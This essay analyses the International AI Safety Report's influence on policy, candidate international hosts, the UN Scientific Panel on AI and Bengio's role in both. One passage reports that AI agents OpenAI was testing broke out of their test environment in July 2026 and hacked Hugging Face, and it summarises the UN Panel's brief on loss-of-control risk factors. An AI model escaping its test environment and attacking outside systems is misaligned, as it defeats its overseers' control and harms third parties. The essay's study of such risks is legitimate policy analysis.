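The clearest endorsement by a summit is still the one from Bletchley, where governments agreed to support a report that nobody had written yet. Bengio still relies on it in his foreword to the 2026 edition, where he traces the Report to "the mandate by world leaders" in 2023. Governments gave the project that mandate before they saw any findings, so it can't show that they agreed with them.

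The Report's organisers and supporters mostly describe it as material for discussion at the later summits. Bengio writes that his team presented the interim report at Seoul. Chappaz and Kyle hoped the first full edition would lay the foundation for the talks in Paris. Before the New Delhi summit, Narayan looked forward to seeing the 2026 edition "showcased", and Bengio's office expected it to inform the discussions. The Chair or the British government was involved in each of these statements.

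Presenting a document at a summit shows less support than endorsing it in the final text, because the host can put it on the programme without asking anyone to agree with it. For example, the United States had a nominee on the panel for the edition written for the Paris summit, but two weeks after that edition came out, the American vice president mocked worries about safety in his speech at the summit.

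Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect treaties from the New Delhi summit, but that coordination between countries "can be informal" and that summits help it along. He may well be right, but informal coordination leaves few documents, so it is difficult to check whether the Report contributed to it.

### Documents that rely on the Report

The Singapore Consensus is the best example of an official project that openly builds on the Report. It lists priorities for technical research on AI safety and came out of a conference that Singapore organised in April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A second conference in May 2026 produced an updated version.

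Song and colleagues took their definition of general-purpose AI from the Report. They also say the 2025 edition inspired their structure, which sorts research into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling systems after release. They link their chapter on risk assessment to the matching chapter of the Report. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call the updated Consensus an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report. The Report describes what researchers know, and the Consensus uses this to suggest what they should study next.

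This is real use, but it falls short of a government citing the Report in its policy. The 2026 version describes itself as "not a policy document", and the contributors to the first version spoke only for themselves.

Many of the people who wrote the Consensus had also worked on the Report, as had many of those who wrote the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is a voluntary way for companies to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act.

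| Document | People with leading roles in both | Members of the Report's secretariat who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Bengio (planning committee), Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper (writing coordinators) | Freya Hempleman of the institute, Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila |
| EU code, safety and security chapter, 2025 | Bengio and Marietje Schaake (chairs), Daniel Privitera (vice-chair) | None among the chairs and vice-chairs |
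| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Bengio (steering committee), Casper and Mindermann (lead writers), Kwan Yee Ng (writing coordinator) | Jonathan Barry of Mila |

The British institute's part in the Consensus was small. Two of its staff besides Hempleman attended in 2025, and at least one attended in 2026. Song and colleagues also name its research agenda among the 13 other sources. Singapore's communications regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, was much more important because its staff helped coordinate the writing both times. Denise Wong, one of its senior officials, is Singapore's member of the Report's panel and took part in both conferences. The panel may therefore be working as intended here, with a nominee's own agency using the findings.

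The code of practice is harder to interpret. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists nine chairs and vice-chairs for the chapter. Bengio led one of the three working groups, with Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar as vice-chairs. Privitera had been lead writer of the Report's 2025 edition, and its secretariat had thanked Rajkumar, a former British government adviser. The European Commission had appointed all nine as independent experts, according to their statement on a website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

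These people surely brought to Brussels what they had learned from the Report. But they were experts before they worked on it, and Bengio would have held much the same views about dangerous models even if Britain had never commissioned a report. The overlap therefore can't show that any rule in the code came from the Report. Comparing the code's successive drafts with the Report would be a better test. Nothing in the list of chairs suggests that the institute had a role, either.

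The clearest citations in government documents are British and date from February 2025, when Kyle used the Report to explain the institute's new priorities. One of them, a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, is the best example of the Report reaching a parliament. It is weak evidence of international influence because Kyle's department was paying for the Report and housed its secretariat.

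The Australian government has its own web page for the 2026 edition. This helps Australian officials find it, but isn't evidence that the government uses the Report.

In September 2026, seven months after publication, Daystar University in Kenya held a launch event for the 2026 edition. The Kenyan newspaper The Standard covered the findings at length, including the low rates of AI use in much of Africa and the dilemma of regulating too early or too late. Its article mentions neither the institute nor Bengio's office. Either may still have helped with the event, as may Kenya's panel member, who in 2025 was an official in the country's technology ministry.

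The Standard also wrote that the Report "proposes" finding software flaws before attackers do. The Report describes safeguards like this but does not recommend policies, a distinction that is easy to lose in a newspaper article. Readers who want to know what to do will probably treat a list of available measures as advice.

### Whether any government acted differently

Nobody seems to have published a study of how many officials read the Report or what they did with it. To show that it had an effect, a researcher would need a specific decision, a record of what officials intended beforehand, and evidence that the Report changed their minds. Kyle's letter doesn't show this, because he cited the Report to support a decision he had already made and insisted that the institute had worked on the same risks all along.

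Ideas are hard to trace even in the Singapore Consensus, where the Report's influence on the text is explicit. The 2025 Consensus contained a short part on resilience research before the Report had a section on the subject. The Report's 2026 edition introduced one, and five months later the 2026 Consensus added societal resilience as a fourth area of research. The idea could have gone from Singapore to the Report and back, probably through Casper and Mindermann, who worked on both. The Report's resilience section may therefore have originated outside the British institute.

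Some people doubt that a voluntary review of research can change much, and the best evidence for this comes from people close to the Report. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that "developing better methods alone is not enough without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". They give the persuasive example of AI-generated sexual abuse images, where they consider the science fairly mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards. Meanwhile, the number of incidents has greatly increased, and another summary of the research would do little to change that.

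The EU's code of practice has an advantage over the International AI Safety Report because the AI Act backs it, while companies face no legal consequences for ignoring the report. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentator expected the code to change companies' practices because it turns the Act's general requirements into concrete standards.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full edition, raises a different objection, that the Report's framing of safety gets in the way of useful policy debate. It argues that policymakers should start from "system safety", an engineering approach that looks at the whole setting in which people use a technology. On this view, a widely read Report could still do harm by encouraging governments to treat safety as a technical problem. The objection probably applies less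 to the 2026 edition, because it covers company practices and societal resilience as well as technical safeguards.

The sceptics are right that there is no proven case of a government changing course because of the Report, but they may be expecting too much of a series whose first full edition came out less than two years ago. Reviews of research often have smaller effects first, such as giving people from different countries the same definitions, and the Singapore Consensus shows that this has begun. If the Report does change decisions, the first examples will probably come from governments without a large AI institute of their own. Officials in Kenya, for example, have fewer alternatives to the Report than British ministers, who can ask their institute for a briefing at any time.

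## Whether the report should have an international host

The UK government has said since January 2025 that its role in running the Report is temporary. In the notes for journalists at the end of the press release for the first full edition, it promised to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". It added that consultations with stakeholders and talks at the UN, in the network of national AI safety institutes and in other forums would inform the choice.

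The government set no deadline and did not explain what would make a home suitable. When Kyle (2025) sent the new edition to the House of Commons science committee that day, he mentioned that the institute hosted the secretariat but not that it might move. The French minister Clara Chappaz said in the press release that the work "must be perpetuated in the long term in the general interest", but did not suggest who should do it.

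### No new host by December 2026

A brief search of the web and news on 4 December 2026 found no announcement of a new host, chair or funder, and no date for a third edition. The search could have missed something obscure, such as a new contract notice, and governments may have discussed candidates in private.

The last known arrangements are therefore those for the 2026 edition, and some of them have probably expired. Ministers had extended Bengio's appointment as Chair by only twelve months for that edition. Britain paid Mila under a contract due to end on 31 March 2026, and the department that signed it no longer exists. The institute presumably still has the secretariat, because nobody has announced an end to the promise made in January 2025.

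On the Report's usual schedule, a third edition would come out in early 2027. At the same point in 2025, the team had published two Key Updates and was two months from releasing a full edition. The silence a year later could mean that the next edition is late, that the team is preparing it quietly, or that there won't be one. The UK government expected more reports when it withdrew its page for the 2025 edition, since it told readers that future ones would appear on the new website. There will also be summits to write for, as hosts have been announced through 2028, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series*.

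The reorganisation of the British government may have caused some delay. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that the peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that setting up a new department would take twelve months, "an eternity in AI", and asked whether the institute could keep up its momentum. Ruth Anderson, the minister who answered him, said that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which is probably one source of the confusion about which part of government it belongs to.

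### The case for the UN and the case against

The main argument for a UN host is its wider membership. The Report's panel has nominees from 29 countries, while the UN has 193 members, most of which had no part in choosing the Chair, the rules or the scope. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, promised that "every country will have a seat at the table of AI" when he launched a new forum on AI in 2025. China has long taken a similar position. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, it favours inclusive, consensus-driven governance through international bodies, and took the same position at Bletchley. Guterres and the Chinese government were talking about AI governance in general, and neither appears to have asked the UN to take over the Report.

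The argument against an international host is that governments slow a report down and bargain over its wording. The IPCC is the usual example. Its line-by-line approval involves 195 governments, and a full cycle takes five to seven years. A report on AI that took that long would describe outdated models. Critics have also accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions in order to reach a compromise.

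A third group wants two reports. Its main text is *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024). The paper came out of a private workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (an American think tank) and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. Not all of its 24 authors agreed with every point.

Pouget and colleagues start from the demands that people make of an international assessment, and argue that these conflict. Governments are more likely to accept a report if many of them take part, but this makes it slower. Covering every country's concerns means covering many subjects, at some cost to coherence. Strict scientific standards favour peer-reviewed research, which leaves out the newest information because companies hold it privately. No single body could meet all of these demands, so they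 propose dividing the work:

- The UN would produce a broad report on the risks and benefits of AI over a cycle of several years. Governments would help to write it, because negotiating the text would itself build support.
- Another international organisation would host a narrow report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Independent scientists would have editorial control, and governments might only endorse the list of questions.

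The second report would be much like the existing one, but with a permanent host, secure funding and more participating countries. The UN could formally request it each year as a source for its own work, and the two could share some experts and staff. Pouget and colleagues advise against closer ties, because a dispute in the UN could then delay the scientists' work.

The idea found some support at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which the paper names as a possible host for the narrow report. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a post on the OECD's AI website, calls the proposal "the beginnings of a solution".

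Pouget and colleagues praised the first year of the British-run process but wrote that the UK government had "unilaterally established the procedures" for it. The government says the Chair and the panel agreed the rules. These accounts could both be true if Britain wrote the rules and the Chair and the panel accepted them.

Claire Dennis, one of the paper's two lead authors, shares her name with a member of the institute's secretariat for the January 2025 edition. They may be the same person, but this is unconfirmed. The Carnegie biography says that the lead author is a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has a background in diplomacy and advised a UN research centre, but it does not mention the institute. A Claire Dennis also co-wrote a 2025 paper on the AI summits with Garfinkel, Ng and colleagues, including Bengio, and Benjamin Prud'homme of the Report's secretariat, so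 the lead author at least seems to have worked with people involved in the Report. The name does not appear in the secretariat lists of November 2025 and February 2026. If they are the same person, the secretariat included someone who had publicly argued for moving it out of Britain, which would suggest that the institute did not strongly object to the argument.

### The candidates

Pouget and colleagues judged three possible hosts for the narrow report on four criteria. A competent host would have money, expertise and connections, and an independent one would be free from capture by any government or company. A robust host could keep working through political and commercial disputes. An inclusive host would involve many countries, at least those that develop the most advanced AI.

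| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

They called these ratings first indications, and two years later some look out of date.

The case for **the network of institutes** has weakened the most. Pouget and colleagues considered the network robust because its members were few, friendly and focused on technical work. Since then its American member has changed its name and mission, and Euronews reported in November 2026 that the institute was being drawn closer to the White House. That autumn's trouble over the British institute's access to new American models also showed that friendly governments can fall out over AI.

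The network has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A British minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute coordinates it (Parallel Parliament). If the network became the Report's host, the same London office might well keep doing the work under an international name. That would meet the wording of the 2025 promise but reassure few of the people who worry about British influence.

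**The OECD** has the most relevant experience. It publishes regular expert reports, such as its *Economic Outlook*, and runs the system through which AI companies report on how they follow a G7 code of conduct. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (summer 2024) advised policymakers to draw on the OECD's expertise.

One precedent is the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 28 countries and the EU, which had its own members but kept its secretariat at the OECD, as Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) recounts. The Report could likewise keep its own panel and chair while the OECD employed the staff. But the OECD has since absorbed the partnership, so the Report may not stay separate for long either. Nor does the precedent solve the problem of China, which belonged to neither body.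 Chinese experts might still take part, as they do now, but their government would be sending a nominee to a project hosted by an organisation it cannot join on equal terms.

**The International Science Council** is a non-governmental body of scientific organisations from around the world. Pouget and colleagues cite its committee that coordinates Antarctic research as an example. Forty-six countries fund the committee and send delegates who set its general direction, and scientists do the rest of the work. The same structure could suit the Report, since governments would have a say in its subjects but not its wording.

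The weakness of this option is funding, because the council mostly raises money project by project. The Report would need donors, and a large donor could gain the kind of influence that people now suspect Britain of having. AI companies might also take requests for information less seriously from a science council than from a government that tests their models.

Pouget and colleagues did not want the UN to host the narrow report. They thought the UN would have to spread its resources over too many subjects and lacked a secretariat as knowledgeable as the British one, which they called "a significant boon" to the interim report. But they conceded that if the world could have only one process, a UN-led scientific report was probably the most viable.

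They did not rate Britain, but on their criteria it would score well on competence and, as a single country, badly on inclusiveness. It looks less robust now than it did in 2024, after the change of department and the trouble over access to models. Still, Britain has produced two full editions on time, and no other candidate has publicly offered to take on the work.

Pouget and colleagues also mention the precedent of the Stern Review, an analysis of the economics of climate change that the UK government published in 2006. It had no formal tie to the UN, but the UN used it widely because it was good. This helps the British case because it shows that a report can have influence abroad while one government pays for it. But the Stern Review was not presented as the shared view of experts from 30 countries, so it had less need to look international.

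### The UN Scientific Panel

While the Report still had no permanent host, the UN General Assembly created its own scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Scientific Panel), by resolution A/RES/79/325 of 26 August 2025. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments that the Panel is supposed to inform, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

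The Panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions and serve as independent experts. Under the resolution, the secretary-general recommends the members and the General Assembly appoints them. Guterres opened nominations at the launch of the Global Dialogue, the journalist Tharin Pillay reported. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. It covers seven domains:

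- the science of AI, its advances and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Panel's scope is far wider than the Report's, especially since the Report's 2026 edition narrowed its own. The Panel covers the environment, which that edition dropped, and the benefits of AI, which the Report mostly leaves out. According to the Canadian newspaper L'Express, the Panel sees considerable potential for health, education and sustainable development, along with risks to human rights and social systems.

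The central warning of the UN panel's preliminary report is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's capabilities. The panel's co-chairs put it more strongly at the launch. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits", a more political remark than anything in the International AI Safety Report.

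The Panel then showed that it could move quickly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. On 21 September the Panel published a brief on the incident, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The Panel found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system. It concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

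A brief like this could be useful to politicians. On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the British AI minister with questions about the same incident and asked for answers by 18 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The brief came out three days after that deadline. To reach world leaders while they were in New York, the Panel released it before it had been edited, as an "advance unedited version".

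| | The Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Agreement at Bletchley in 2023 to support one report; Britain says participating countries agreed that it should keep the secretariat for now | General Assembly resolution of August 2025 |
| Scope | General-purpose AI; since 2026, its emerging risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in seven domains |
| Selection | British ministers appoint the Chair, who appoints the writers; governments nominate an advisory panel | Open nominations; the secretary-general recommends 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them |
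| Secretariat | The institute and Mila | United Nations |
| Speed | First text after six and a half months; full editions about a year apart, with two Key Updates between them | First text after ten months; annual reports, with thematic briefs between them |

Pouget and colleagues had proposed that the UN work slowly and closely with governments and leave fast, technical work on dangerous AI to another body. The UN instead chose independent experts who publish every year, and their first brief was about loss of control, one of the Report's core subjects.

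The authors had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might water down the content on risks and still fail to win governments over. Judging by the brief, the content on risks does not seem to have been watered down so far. It is too early to know whether the process will win governments over, because the Panel's first annual report after the preliminary one is not due until May 2027.

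The overlap weakens the argument that a separate report is faster. Ten weeks for a brief is quick by the standards of either body, though in 2024 people could reasonably assume that anything at the UN would be slow. The better arguments for a separate report are now that one editor can decide on its wording and that its staff work among people who test AI models every day. These features also make some people uneasy about the British secretariat.

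### Bengio in both chairs

Bengio chaired the Report's last edition and now co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel. He is also scientific director of LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. If ministers have renewed his appointment as the Report's chair, he holds a post from the British government while co-chairing a UN body that is supposed to be independent of governments. There is no sign that Britain has used this connection, but a government that disliked the Panel's findings could easily use it to attack the Panel.

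Bengio's double role has weakened one part of the British case. In 2024, one reason to keep the secretariat in London was that moving it could waste the experience gained from the first editions. Much of that experience is Bengio's, and he has already taken it to the UN. If he also tells the UN's members what the research shows, they need a second report from him with a British secretariat less.

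Having the same man lead both reports also makes it less useful to have two. When separate groups of experts reach the same conclusion, readers can be more confident in it. The Panel's preliminary report describes a problem very like the Report's "evidence dilemma", but this is weaker confirmation than it would be if the reports had different leaders, even though he shared the Panel's chair and 39 other people sat on it.

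But the double role is an even stronger argument against moving the Report to the UN, because the two reports would then share a chair and a host, and it would be hard to explain why both existed. With the secretariat elsewhere, the Report at least has different staff and writers, who answer to different people. Pouget and colleagues wanted some overlap in experts, and a shared chair ensures that each body knows what the other is doing.

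The obvious solution is to keep the reports separate and find the Report a new chair. This would make them somewhat more independent of each other again and leave Bengio with one annual report instead of two. It would also be risky, because his reputation is a large part of why governments and sceptical researchers joined. Unless the rules changed, British ministers would presumably choose his successor, which would draw attention to their role in a way that reappointing him would not.

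### What the American position changes

In September 2026 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*). A year earlier his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the Security Council that the US would "totally reject all efforts" by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. According to CSIS, the administration sees governance by an international body as an obstacle to innovation.

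Taken literally, neither statement is about a research review. The Report controls nothing and recommends no policies, and that would not change if the UN published it. But American officials are unlikely to make this distinction. Their government withdrew its name from the Report when the host was Britain, a close ally, so it would probably not add its name back if the UN became the host.

This is a real disadvantage of a UN host. The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, and a report that the US government treats as part of a "globalist scheme" would have trouble reaching the officials who matter most. The companies might be easier to reach. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the Security Council the same month and asked for international cooperation, and both companies reviewed the 2026 edition.

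The American position doesn't help Britain's case much either. One attraction of a British host was that it could keep both the United States and China involved, but it has not kept the United States. If the United States will stay out whoever the host is, the other governments can choose the host that suits them. China would probably prefer the UN, and some other countries may too. More than 20 signed an open letter during the General Assembly that called on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" to govern AI, although that is about a ninth of the UN's membership and the letter was not about reviewing research.

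The OECD may be the candidate most exposed to US opposition, because it usually works by consensus and the United States is a member. An administration that opposes international work on AI could block the Report there, whereas at the UN it can be outvoted in the General Assembly. The International Science Council would not need US consent, but it would need outside funding. Britain could provide that funding and give up the secretariat. This would be a fairly cheap way for Britain to keep its promise, since the published contracts with Mila came to less than £1 million for two full editions and the interim report.
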